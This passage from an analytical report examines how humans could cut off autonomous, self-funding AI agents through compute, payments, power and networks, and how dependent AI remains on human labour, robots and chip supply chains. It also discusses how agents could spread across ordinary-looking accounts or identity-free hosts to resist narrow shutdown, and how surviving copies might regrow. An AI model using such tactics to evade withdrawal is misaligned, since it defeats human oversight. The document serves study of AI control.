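| Cloud account | The hosting company or a reseller | Minutes to hours | Little for one account; severe for a whole data centre |
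| Payment service | Payment companies, exchanges and issuers of dollar-pegged coins | Minutes to freeze funds; longer if the agent has other savings | Little for one account; severe for a whole payment network |
| Network connection | Internet providers, cable operators and governments | Minutes to hours | Little for one address; severe for a region |
| Electricity | Site owners, utilities and grid operators | Seconds to days, depending on backup power | Other users of the same site or grid lose service |
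| Replacement chips | A few chipmakers, their suppliers and governments | Often years, because existing chips keep working | Little if sellers refuse one buyer; enormous if production stops |

People can withdraw most of these supports either narrowly or broadly. Closing one account hardly affects anyone else, but somebody has to know which account belongs to the agent. Shutting down a data centre or cutting off a region requires much less knowledge but hurts everyone who relies on it. An agent that spreads its work over many ordinary-looking accounts pushes people towards the broader option, even if it can't prevent either.

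The AI model is often the easiest thing to withdraw from an autonomous agent. Five of the six OpenLife agents ran on models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so those companies could have stopped them. The sixth ran on a local model, and developers can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. According to Nancy, Buterin objected to Automaton because agents that rely on a few AI companies are hardly self-sovereign. He also objected that such agents lengthen the feedback loop through which people correct AI.

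Agents that pay in cryptocurrency may have very few suppliers. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* describes Conway Cloud, which offers Automaton agents both servers and access to AI models without an identity check. That one company could cut an agent off from both. Circle, which issues USDC, can also freeze the coins at a particular address, while Bitcoin has no issuer that can do this.

Governments have cut off whole networks before. Egypt's did so for five days in early 2011, and the OECD estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more. A richer country that runs its payments and hospitals online would lose far more, so its government would presumably need strong evidence of danger before shutting down networks to stop an AI agent.

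### Electricity as a safety lever

One proposal would use the electricity supply to make large AI systems easier to monitor and, if necessary, stop. Software can move between countries in seconds, but a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, transformers, cooling and a grid connection, which often takes years to arrange. Under the proposal, governments would allow that connection only if operators disclosed what kind of AI work a site does and who its main customers are, let auditors check the claims, and maintained a tested procedure for cutting the power.

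Power companies already impose some conditions of this kind to protect the grid. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has a special tariff for cryptocurrency mining that lets it make those customers cut their demand to 5 percent of its recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Google has agreed with US utilities to reduce its data centres' demand by up to a gigawatt at critical times. These arrangements show that large computing sites can accept interruptions if everyone plans for them.

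The planning may be the most useful part of the proposal. A site that runs a dangerous AI system may also store a hospital's records or process a bank's payments. If its operator has already worked out which machines do what, the authorities can cut off the AI system with much less harm to everyone else. Without that information, they may have to choose between shutting down the whole site and leaving the AI system running.

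Companies could get around the proposal by generating their own power, splitting the work among smaller sites or moving to a country with looser rules. It would also do little about a self-funding agent on a single rented server, which uses too little electricity to stand out. Controls on electricity would work better against the training of a frontier model, or against thousands of copies running in one place, than against a few copies scattered among ordinary customers.

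### A recall inside one company

Withdrawal is simplest when one organisation controls the AI system and everything it runs on. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and uses its strongest models to continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

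OpenAI could order the pause itself, without tracing a wallet, persuading a foreign hosting company or getting a court's permission, and the pause presumably delayed mainly its own work. This is good evidence that a developer can stop its most advanced work for eleven days, and that at least one developer was willing to. It is much weaker evidence that a model could be stopped once it has spread to computers its developer does not control.

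### Stopping growth and removing every copy

For that harder case, the closest precedents are computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, and botnets, which are networks of infected computers under someone's remote control. Their history shows why stopping growth is much easier than removing every copy. If each copy of a program starts new ones at an average rate *s* per day, and people remove copies at a rate *d*, then the number of copies after *t* days is roughly

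$$N(t) = N_0\,e^{(s-d)t}$$

where N₀ is the number at the start. Suppose there are 10,000 copies, *s* is 3 percent a day and *d* is 4 percent. Growth has ended, because removals outpace additions. But the total falls by only about 1 percent a day, and it takes about two and a half years to get down to one copy.

Stopping a program's growth may take little effort if it is growing slowly. In Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulation with income, the fleet started 268 new servers and lost 190 over 510 days, a net gain of about one a week. If hosting companies had removed one more server each week, growth would have more or less stopped.

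The formula assumes that the last copies are as easy to find as the first, which is usually untrue. The worm Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected several million Windows computers. Microsoft had already released a patch, and a coalition of companies and researchers took control of the web addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions. The attackers eventually abandoned the worm. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reported that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the coalition stepped in, and that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference. Infections disappeared more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP, which dates from 2001.

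Police had more success in removing the botnet Emotet, but it came back. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers in the roughly ten months before police from eight countries took over Emotet's servers in January 2021. The infected machines took instructions from those servers, so in April the police could send them a file that uninstalled Emotet. But criminals still had the code and a reason to use it, and they began rebuilding the botnet that November. By March 2022 the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines, and Emotet was still sending spam in 2023.

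Self-funding agents are easier to stop than both in one respect, because an agent on a rented server loses the server when it stops paying. Conficker lasted partly because the owners of infected computers kept paying for the electricity, often without knowing the worm was there. If people cut off a self-funding agent's income, most of its running copies should disappear once their savings and prepaid rent run out. Cutting off income would not help against a program that takes over other people's computers, and Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that researchers have already built a prototype of self-spreading software driven by AI models.

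Cutting off income would not remove stored copies either, because an AI model's files cost very little to keep. The Conficker infections that remained in 2015 did little once the attackers had gone, but a capable agent that somebody restarted might look for new income and new hosts. If the agent's main harm is fraud, people could probably tolerate a few surviving copies, as they do with old worms. But if a single copy could rebuild the whole population of agents, people would have to find every copy or keep detecting and cutting off each new attempt.

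## The human work behind AI hardware today

People work at every stage of producing the servers that an AI agent might rent, from the mine to the data centre. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, an interactive map of the supply chain behind AI, shows 109 stages in 15 countries, with 213 dependencies between them. At 32 of the stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. Machines do much of the work, but people still supply, adjust and repair them.

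### From quartz to a finished server

Accounts of the chip supply chain often begin at Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina with unusually pure quartz. Miners blast and haul the rock, and plant workers crush it and use acid to remove impurities. Manufacturers mostly make this quartz into crucibles for melting silicon, since a less pure crucible would contaminate the melt. Little of it ends up in chips, whose silicon comes from more common quartz. Furnace crews heat that quartz with carbon to remove the oxygen, and chemical plants purify the resulting silicon. Wafer makers then melt the silicon, draw it slowly out of the crucible as a single large crystal, saw the crystal into thin discs called wafers, and polish them.

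A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on each wafer in many hundreds of steps, which take about three months for an advanced chip. In a modern fab, small vehicles on ceiling rails carry the wafers between machines, so people rarely touch them. The staff spend their time replacing worn machine parts, adjusting settings and finding out why a batch has come out badly. Other workers keep the fab supplied. A fab can use 10 million gallons of water a day, according to Globaia, all of it purified until impurities are measured in parts per quadrillion. Fabs also need helium, and Qatar produces about 30 percent of the world's supply. Waronomics' *AI Runs on Helium, Copper, and Electricians* describes how helium prices soared when hostilities involving Iran disrupted Qatar's production.

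The hardest machines to replace are those for lithography, which prints circuit patterns on the wafer with light. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light, which they generate by vaporising 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Only ASML, a company in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, makes them. It buys the mirrors from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf. The blogger dnhkng, in *The Silicon Leash*, puts the number of its suppliers at more than 5,000. At the end of 2024, not counting suppliers' staff, ASML had more than 40,000 employees, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced AI chips, had more than 80,000.

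Packaging plants cut the wafer into chips, mount each AI chip beside stacks of memory on a shared base, and test the result. The base contains an insulating film whose ingredients Globaia traces to Brazilian sugarcane. Other factories fit the packages onto boards and the boards into servers. This work is spread across several countries. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes how American companies such as NVIDIA design most AI chips, fabs in Taiwan and South Korea manufacture them, and both American and Asian companies supply the memory. Drivers, pilots, dockworkers and customs officers handle the parts in transit.

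### The labour in a one-gigawatt site

The servers then need a building and a power supply. CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimates how much on-site labour these take. It measures labour in person-years, where one person-year is a full-time job for a year. Each megawatt of new data centre capacity takes about 5 person-years, each megawatt of power generation takes 6, and the transmission lines add 0.05. A site that draws one gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, and gets new power plants to match would therefore take

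$$1{,}000 \times (5 + 6 + 0.05) = 11{,}050 \text{ person-years}$$

If the work took two years, about 5,500 people would be working at any one time, split between the data centre and the power plants. Electricians at the data centre would work 1.8 million hours, or about 900 person-years. CSIS assumes 1,800 electrician-hours for each megawatt of an AI data centre, compared with 200 to 400 for an ordinary office building, because a rack of AI servers draws 40 to 50 kilowatts and needs precise wiring with several layers of backup.

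These coefficients are modelling assumptions, but one real site suggests they are about right. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports that more than 5,000 people were working at the 1.2-gigawatt Stargate site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. At 5 person-years per megawatt, that data centre would need 6,000 person-years of work, or a little over 14 months for 5,000 people.

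The total of 11,050 still undercounts the people involved. It leaves out the factory workers who make the turbines, transformers, cables and chips. It is also based on one megawatt of generating capacity for each megawatt of demand, but wind and solar would need more because they run below full capacity most of the time.

Running the site takes far fewer people than building it. *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center* (Goldman and Rapp, 2026) cites a US Chamber of Commerce figure that a typical data centre supports fewer than 200 local jobs, such as technicians, facilities staff and security guards. With 200 employees, a one-gigawatt site would have to operate for 55 years before its permanent staff had put in as much labour as its builders. A typical data centre is much smaller than a gigawatt, so a site this size would probably need more staff, but even with 1,000 employees it would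 take 11 years.

AI systems therefore need many more people to expand their hardware than to keep it running. If every construction worker walked off the job, existing AI systems would keep working but would get no new data centres. A walkout by a few hundred technicians and facilities staff at a large site would threaten the systems running there. Training replacements would be slow in either case, since apprenticeships for electricians and cooling technicians last four to five years.

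### Power crews and repair technicians

A data centre's own staff are only a small part of the workforce that keeps it running, because most sites depend on a grid that other people maintain. The International Energy Agency put the number of energy workers worldwide at 76 million in 2024. Of these, 22.6 million worked in electricity, from generation to local distribution and storage, according to a report on the same study in the trade publication Power Peak Digest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Utilities* series shows 420,600 US jobs in electric power generation, transmission and distribution in 2025. In *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers*, the bureau also counted 127,400 such workers in 2024 and notes that they need long training on the job.

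AI has not yet taken over much of this work. More than half of energy workers have what the IEA calls applied technical roles, such as electricians, pipefitters and line workers, compared with a quarter of workers across the economy. Companies use AI to speed up permits, improve safety and train staff, but the IEA finds that AI does little to reduce the need for people who build and repair things by hand. Many of those people will soon retire, with 1.4 grid workers nearing retirement for every young worker who joins, and 1.7 in nuclear power.

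In data centres, AI has started to diagnose faulty machines, while technicians still carry out the repairs. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google uses for this. It cites estimates that a cluster of 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, suffers a failure every 15 to 18 minutes, or 80 to 96 a day. When monitoring software detects a problem, it takes the machine out of service and runs hours of tests on it. Any of the machine's more than 100 replaceable parts might be at fault. An AI model combines the test results with a map of how the parts connect, identifies the likely faulty part and prescribes a repair. A technician then carries out the repair, often by unplugging a part and plugging it back in. If the machine still fails its tests, the process starts again, and after enough failed attempts an expert technician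 takes over.

The diagnosis system in *HardwareDx* has run for six months in more than 50 clusters and has reduced downtime on GPU machines by 18.3 percent. Better diagnosis presumably saves technicians some unnecessary part swaps. The system automates only the diagnosis, however, and people still do the repairs. An AI population without people would lack that manual labor, though robots might eventually provide it.

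### What would fail first if the work stopped

If everyone along the chain stopped work on the same day, the failures would probably come in roughly this order:

| What fails | How soon | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Hours to days | Guess |
| Backup generators | One to several days | Typical fuel stores |
| Cooling | Weeks to months, if power lasts | Guess |
| Half of the servers | About 8 to 22 months, if power and cooling last | Calculation from measured failures |
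| Half of the AI chips | Probably 8 years or more, if someone moves them to working servers | Calculation from measured failures |
| Supply of new chips | Immediately, with years or decades to restart | Guess |

The first row is guesswork because nobody has tested how long a large grid would last unattended. Automatic controls can balance small changes in supply and demand, but people deal with faults, deliver fuel and cut back trees. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees while a software fault kept alarms from the control room staff. The failure spread within hours, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. AI systems might keep an unattended grid running longer by making the control room's decisions, but without robots they could not clear a fallen tree or unload coal. Some hydroelectric plants might run unattended for weeks.

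The later rows only matter for servers that still have electricity, perhaps from a solar farm with batteries next door. Those servers would depend on pumps, filters and clean water. At 40 to 50 kilowatts per rack, heat builds up so quickly that chips would have to shut down within minutes of a complete cooling failure. Spare pumps would postpone the shutdown, perhaps by weeks or months, though that is only a guess.

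The evidence on servers is much better. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, according to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). At eight GPUs to a server, this is about 1.4 interruptions per server per year. Many interruptions require no repair. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and that in a separate study with 256 GPUs it could resolve 73 percent. If those shares held at Meta, each server would have between 0.37 and 1.07 more serious failures a year. Call this rate *f*. If every serious failure put a server out of action for good, half the servers would be gone after

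$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{f}$$

years, which gives a range from about 8 months to 22 months. Data centres keep spare machines, and Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, projects that large systems need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to absorb GPU failures. By the same arithmetic, 20 percent extra servers would make up for the losses for two to six months.

The calculation mixes data from different companies. It is probably too pessimistic, because software can fix some serious failures by remotely resetting a chip or rebooting a machine. Lablup, a Korean company, recorded 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 newer GPUs. The GPUs' own software reported ten of these, all of types for which NVIDIA recommends a restart, reset or reboot, which software could attempt without a technician.

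Chips last longer than the servers around them. For *DumpsterCluster* (2026), Cao, Guo and colleagues bought 128 second-hand NVIDIA V100 GPUs, a 2018 model that data centres had retired, and ran them for a year in second-hand servers. They tested the parts first and rejected the weak ones. During the year, one GPU, five ordinary processors and two network cards failed, and a restart or reboot fixed another 50 incidents. The GPU failure rate was less than 1 percent a year, though with only one failure observed, the true rate could easily be several times higher.

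The same trial shows why someone has to do repairs even when the chips still work. The 128 GPUs were in 16 servers. If each of the eight failed parts had disabled a different server and nobody had replaced them, half of the cluster would have been out of use within a year, even though nearly all of its GPUs still worked.

Meta's data suggest an upper limit on how quickly newer chips stop working. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) attributes 30 percent of the Llama 3 interruptions to GPUs and the links between them, and another 17 percent to the GPUs' memory. At that rate, about 8 percent of the GPUs would have a fault each year. Even if every fault destroyed a GPU, about half would still work after eight years. The rate could rise as chips age, so longer projections are unreliable. Network equipment also fails rarely. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.051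 percent of the switches that connect racks at Alibaba had a critical error or crash each month, or roughly 0.6 percent a year.

Data centres typically retire GPUs after about three years because faster models have come out and warranties have expired. Cao and colleagues used retired V100 GPUs to run a language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The machines were cheap to buy but used far more electricity per word than new ones would. An AI population that could make no new chips might therefore run on old ones for years, as long as it had enough power and some way to open servers and replace parts.

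Chip production would stop immediately, and restarting it is the least certain part of the sequence. Building a fab normally takes three to five years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but that is when builders, suppliers and experienced staff are all available. Even with its staff still in place, Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, took more than a month to return to normal production after a winter storm cut its power in February 2021. No comparable figure exists for an abandoned fab, whose machines would have spent months without clean air, steady temperatures or maintenance.

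### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Even with its machines in perfect condition, a fab would need people who knew how to run it. In Cotra and Lee's conversation, Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might well take decades to restart the fabs. There would be plenty of capable people, but they would lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that workers have not written down. Lee gives the example of thousands of people in Taiwan who each know something very specific, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem.

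Differences in yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, are some evidence that this knowledge matters. According to dnhkng, TSMC reached yields of 80 to 90 percent or more on one generation of chips while Samsung struggled to reach 50 percent, even though both use ASML's machines. TSMC also required engineers for its new factory in Arizona to train in Taiwan for 12 to 18 months. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* likewise stresses that fabs need hard-to-replicate know-how to make enough working chips to be profitable.

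The yield figures are second-hand, since chipmakers treat yields as trade secrets, and the two companies' processes differ in more than their staff's experience. The figures are also better evidence about competition than about survival. Making chips with a 50 percent yield is ruinous for a company whose rival achieves 90 percent, but an AI population with no rivals could still use the half that worked. It could also make older chips like the V100s, which TSMC made without extreme ultraviolet light, so it would not need the machines that are hardest to replace.

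Cotra has two replies to Lee. First, she argues that companies will already have trained AI systems to do the Taiwanese workers' jobs, because automating those jobs is profitable, so the systems would have the knowledge before the workers left. The training would use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that work. Second, she argues that AI systems may become so good at learning in general that they don't need the workers' knowledge. They could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

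Lee doubted that the profit motive was strong enough for the first reply to hold. Replacing a fab's workers would save their wages, but he questioned whether the fab would run much faster without them, since most routine tasks were probably automated already. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, pointed out that American attempts to build fabs had run short of trained people. Cotra added that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can supply, so making new fabs easier to open would be worth a great deal. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but thought the difficulty of passing on tacit knowledge might be what holds them back.

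The shortage of staff gives companies a reason to record what their experts do and train AI systems on it, and they can do this while the experts are still there to correct mistakes. In that respect, Lee's scenario is harsher than the gradual automation Cotra expects, because his experts vanish overnight. Lee acknowledges that AI might by then have absorbed much of the routine work. A fab can depend on thousands of companies that each make one obscure valve or chemical, but the incentive is weaker for them. As Collier suggested, such a company may see little reason to train an AI system to replace its few specialists. Cotra expects robots with general skills to cover those jobs.

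The success of trial and error would depend partly on how long each trial takes. An AI system can test a piece of software in seconds, but an advanced wafer spends about three months in the fab, and a mistake at an early step may not show up until the finished chip fails a test. Engineers can shorten the wait by examining wafers after individual steps, and AI systems might learn more from each wafer than people do. Still, if getting a fab right took 20 complete attempts, one after another, it would take five years. Running different experiments on many wafers at once would cut that time, as long as the equipment kept working and the supplies lasted.

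### How many people AI needs

Cotra wants to replace general arguments about AI's dependence on people with a number. She proposes mapping the whole AI production stack and counting the people, machines and power plants needed to sustain today's AI systems. Researchers could then track how the number of people needed falls as automation advances. Cotra did not know of an existing count but guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed.

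Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power when GPT-5 was current to run the equivalent of about 7 million workers. Other companies also run AI systems, and capacity has grown since then, but if Cotra's guess is right, digital workers may not greatly outnumber the people who keep them running.

Most of those people don't work for AI in any ordinary sense. If AI used 1 percent of the world's electricity, its proportional share of the 22.6 million electricity workers would be 226,000. But a grid can't run with 1 percent of its crews, and the line to a data centre needs repair whether or not it also serves a town. AI therefore depends on far more workers than its share of electricity use would suggest.

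The number of people needed also depends on how long the AI systems have to keep running. For one week, they need the people who run power stations, grids and data centres. Over a year, they also need the technicians who replace broken parts and the factories that make the parts. Over ten years, they also need the fabs and all their suppliers, and the farmers, doctors and teachers who support all these workers. Cotra's figure of tens of millions makes most sense for the longer periods. Reducing the number to a few thousand would be much easier for a week than for a decade.

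Lee expects the number of people needed to stay high in the long term. He said a few thousand people working alongside millions of robots would not be enough, because the leftover jobs are scattered around the world, in places such as a mine in Chile, a telephone pole or a crawl space. If a robot did 99 percent of each job but a person had to be nearby for the remaining 1 percent, many people would still be needed. He could not say whether the total would be millions or hundreds of millions. The argument would be weaker if robots could travel or if equipment were redesigned to eliminate the awkward jobs.

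As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the count that Cotra asked for. Several groups have mapped the stack in other ways. Globaia plots 394 mines, factories and offices but doesn't give the number of workers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, measures how concentrated each layer is, from minerals to models. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) classifies the business relationships between companies.

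Official statistics do cover parts of the stack over time. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, employment in US electric power fell from 550,200 in 1990 to 380,600 in 2021. Utilities may have moved some of that work to outside contractors. Employment has risen by about 10 percent since 2021, in the same years that AI companies built most of their data centres. A continued decline might have been an early sign of the shrinkage Cotra wants to track.

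## Robots, automated factories and machines that make machines

AI systems will need fewer people only if machines can take over more physical work. Industrial robots have done some of this work for sixty years, and factories now install roughly half a million of them a year. Most of these robots repeat programmed motions at a fixed station. Many of the jobs that people still do in the AI production stack, such as swapping a server's power supply or unblocking a pump, vary from day to day. Makers of humanoid robots, which have a torso, arms and usually legs, hope to sell one machine that can do most of these jobs.

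### Humanoid robots in 2026

Estimates for 2025 range from 13,317 humanoid robots shipped (International Business Times, *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026*) to 16,000 installed (Mreža, *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*). Production then rose steeply. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives counts of 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from another research firm, Counterpoint Research, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000.

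Some of the gap probably comes from disagreement about what a humanoid is. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that Unitree, the second-largest maker, complains that Agibot, the largest, includes wheeled robots with human-shaped torsos. Even the lowest count is nearly four times the 5,100 that the same firm found a year earlier. The two research firms expect between 50,000 and 60,000 for the whole of 2026. If each robot could replace a person, they would replace fewer than 1 percent of the tens of millions of people who, by Cotra's guess, keep today's AI systems running.

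Most humanoid robots don't work in manufacturing or logistics. In Counterpoint's figures, 33.6 percent of the robots went into entertainment, 27 percent into research and collecting training data, and 19 percent into guiding visitors in public places. Manufacturing took 12.8 percent and logistics 4.9 percent, together about 3,900 robots. An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* reports that Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 percent. But "commercial" may include robots that greet shoppers, and the article adds that few of the robots do economically valuable work yet.

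Robot prices are already low. Unitree's child-sized G1 costs about $13,500, and 1X, which makes home robots, takes orders for its NEO at $20,000. Tesla is aiming for $20,000 to $30,000 for its full-sized Optimus. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a person paid $30 an hour. This assumes the robot works 1,000 hours without interruption at a human pace.

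The best-known factory trial accumulated hours much more slowly. Robots from the American company Figure worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina for 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 robot-hours, according to International Business Times. That is about 72 parts an hour and less than four hours of work a day. At that rate, a robot would take nearly nine months to earn back $30,000, provided it did as much in an hour as a person. This estimate leaves out supervision, repairs and the cost of running the AI model.

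The BMW totals also leave out how often the robots broke down or needed help. Makers of humanoids rarely publish the average number of working hours between failures, which matters a great deal in a system with no human repairers. Suppose a robot fails after *M* hours of work on average, and a repair takes *r* hours of another robot's time. The share of the fleet's working time that goes into repairs is then

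$$\frac{r}{M}$$

If each repair takes ten hours, repairs take up 2 percent of the fleet's time when each robot fails every 500 hours, and half when each fails every 20 hours. If the repair time *r* is longer than the time between failures *M*, the robots cannot keep themselves working even with unlimited spare parts. This assumes that one robot can repair another, which depends largely on the repairing robot's hands.

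### Bodies or control software

Robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, thinks humanoids will not get much further with the training method most companies use. Figure and Tesla, for example, train their robots largely on video of people doing tasks. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argues that video leaves out most of what a hand does.

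The argument starts with machine-learning systems that transcribe speech, label images or write text. These systems learned from huge amounts of data, but engineers had first put the data into a useful form. For speech, they could draw on decades of work by telephone companies on which parts of a sound signal a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled, dropped matches and took four times as long.

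Brooks adds that robot hands are not good enough. No one has built jointed fingers with the strength and working life that industry needs, so most factory robots still use suction cups or grippers with two flat jaws. Brooks cites the roboticist Benjie Holson, a colleague, for the estimate that robots trained on human demonstrations are precise to about 1 to 3 centimetres, which is good enough for handling a towel but far too coarse for plugging in a cable. Brooks concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots.

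Binder argues instead that hardware is not what holds robots back. People have used remotely controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build structures under the sea and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. If a person can do skilled work with hands this crude, a sufficiently capable AI system should be able to as well. People could also redesign the work, for instance by mounting a tool directly on a robot's arm so that the robot doesn't have to grip it.

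The evidence from remote control is mixed. Early nuclear manipulators linked the operator's hand to the gripper mechanically, so the operator could feel some of the force. Surgical robots support Binder better, because surgeons used the leading model for more than 20 years without force feedback, working largely by sight. Even so, people accepted the slowness and cost of remote control mainly where nobody could be present. The match experiment can support either side. The woman lit the match with numb fingertips, which suggests that losing touch slows a task more than it prevents it. But she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm, which is more than many robots can sense.

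Brooks and Binder are also partly answering different questions. Brooks doubts that robots can learn dexterity from video with current methods. Binder asks what an AI system could do with robots once it could do every remote job that people do, including those that require real-time control. Both could be right if robots learn dexterity slowly from video but an AI system that can plan, experiment and remember learns it quickly.

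Software is one of the limits today. In *Import AI 480*, Clark describes Realtime-Bench, which tests models on games and websites that keep changing while the model thinks. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, at 36 percent. With the clock paused, some models came close to 70 or 80 percent. Robots usually rely on smaller, faster control programs for quick reactions, so the result applies to them only indirectly.

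Companies have also begun collecting the data Brooks found missing. Clark describes Tactus, a thin glove from Meta that records fingertip forces and hand position while a person works, and suggests that an AI system acting on its own might pay people to wear such gloves. Figure's latest robot has fingertip sensors that can detect a force of 3 grams.

Brooks also objects that full-sized walking robots are dangerous to stand near, because a robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass and needs about eight times the energy to stay upright. He advises people to keep three metres away. This danger could delay humanoids in shared workplaces for years, but it matters less for industrial self-sufficiency because it would not be an obstacle in a factory with no people.

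### Factories with few people in them

Purpose-built automation has gone much further than humanoids, and it is older than most accounts of AI suggest. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a group of six computer-controlled machine tools at the American company Ingersoll-Rand that could make about 500 different parts. Three operators and a supervisor ran them for a 12-hour shift. The same output would have taken about 30 manually operated machines and 30 operators.

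In 1980 the Japanese company FANUC announced a plant in which robots would build other robots. It expected to need only 100 supervisory staff to make robots and other equipment worth about $70 million in the first year. Within five years, it hoped to reach $300 million with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual workforce for that output. FANUC later built such factories. According to press accounts from the early 2000s, its robots assembled about 50 robots a day and ran for up to 30 days without supervision.

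Machines have helped to make machines for more than forty years without runaway growth. One reason is that the plant still depended on workers elsewhere, who made the steel, bearings and chips it bought and who are not included in its staff numbers. A robot factory with no staff would automate only final assembly, and would still stop if deliveries stopped.

Humanoid makers also want to use their own products. Figure's factory is designed to make 12,000 robots a year, and the company plans to have humanoids help build others there. Agibot made its 10,000th robot in March 2026, about three months after its 5,000th. China Economic Net reports that Chinese makers have put robots to work on trial factory lines, and it shows humanoids sorting smartphones on a conveyor belt at a Beijing trade fair. Sorting identical phones is much more like the work industrial robots already do than like repairing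 the conveyor.

Chip factories are among the most automated plants in the world, partly because they move so few kinds of object. Vehicles on ceiling rails carry wafers in standard sealed boxes that every machine accepts. Maintenance is much less uniform. Technicians open a machine's vacuum chamber, scrub off deposits, fit new parts, close it and run test wafers until the results are right again. In December 2024 the equipment maker Lam Research introduced Dextro, a robot arm on a cart. Guided by a technician, it does some of this work on Lam's etching machines, such as tightening bolts and cleaning chamber walls. Dextro is early evidence that robots can take over chip factory maintenance task by task, although it works on only a few models of machine, all designed by Lam.

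Human hands remain important in ordinary factories too. Brooks, who has visited more than 100 factories in Asia, Europe and the United States, reports that millions of workers spend all day on tasks about as fiddly as lighting a match.

### Machines that copy themselves

A stricter measure of progress is how much of itself a machine can make. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce. In his scheme, a machine surrounded by spare parts follows instructions on a tape. It finds the right parts, joins them into a second machine, copies the tape into that machine and switches it on. The tape needs no description of itself, because the machine just duplicates it. This answered a common objection that a self-reproducing machine would need a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Von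 Neumann also proved that reproduction was possible in an idealised grid of cells, each of which could be in one of 29 states.

The machine in the sea of parts does all its own assembly but makes none of its parts, so the difficulty depends on what it is supplied with. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) gives an extreme case in which a robot "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise finished.

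That volume contains the 1980 NASA study behind *Replicating systems concepts*. Its chapter on *Feasibility* proposes four demonstrations of increasing difficulty:

- A robot builds a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy builds another.
- The robot also assembles other useful products.
- The robot receives only metal bars, sheets and other stock, and has to make every part, including the parts of the machines that make parts.
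- The robot starts from ore and soil.

Self-assembling robots are still at the first of these. In 2005 a group at Cornell University showed a stack of four motorised cubes building a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes. In 2025 a group at Columbia University showed bar-shaped robots with magnetic ends that joined into larger bodies and added more bars to move better. People made every cube and bar, with the motors and electronics already inside, so the robots made none of their own parts.

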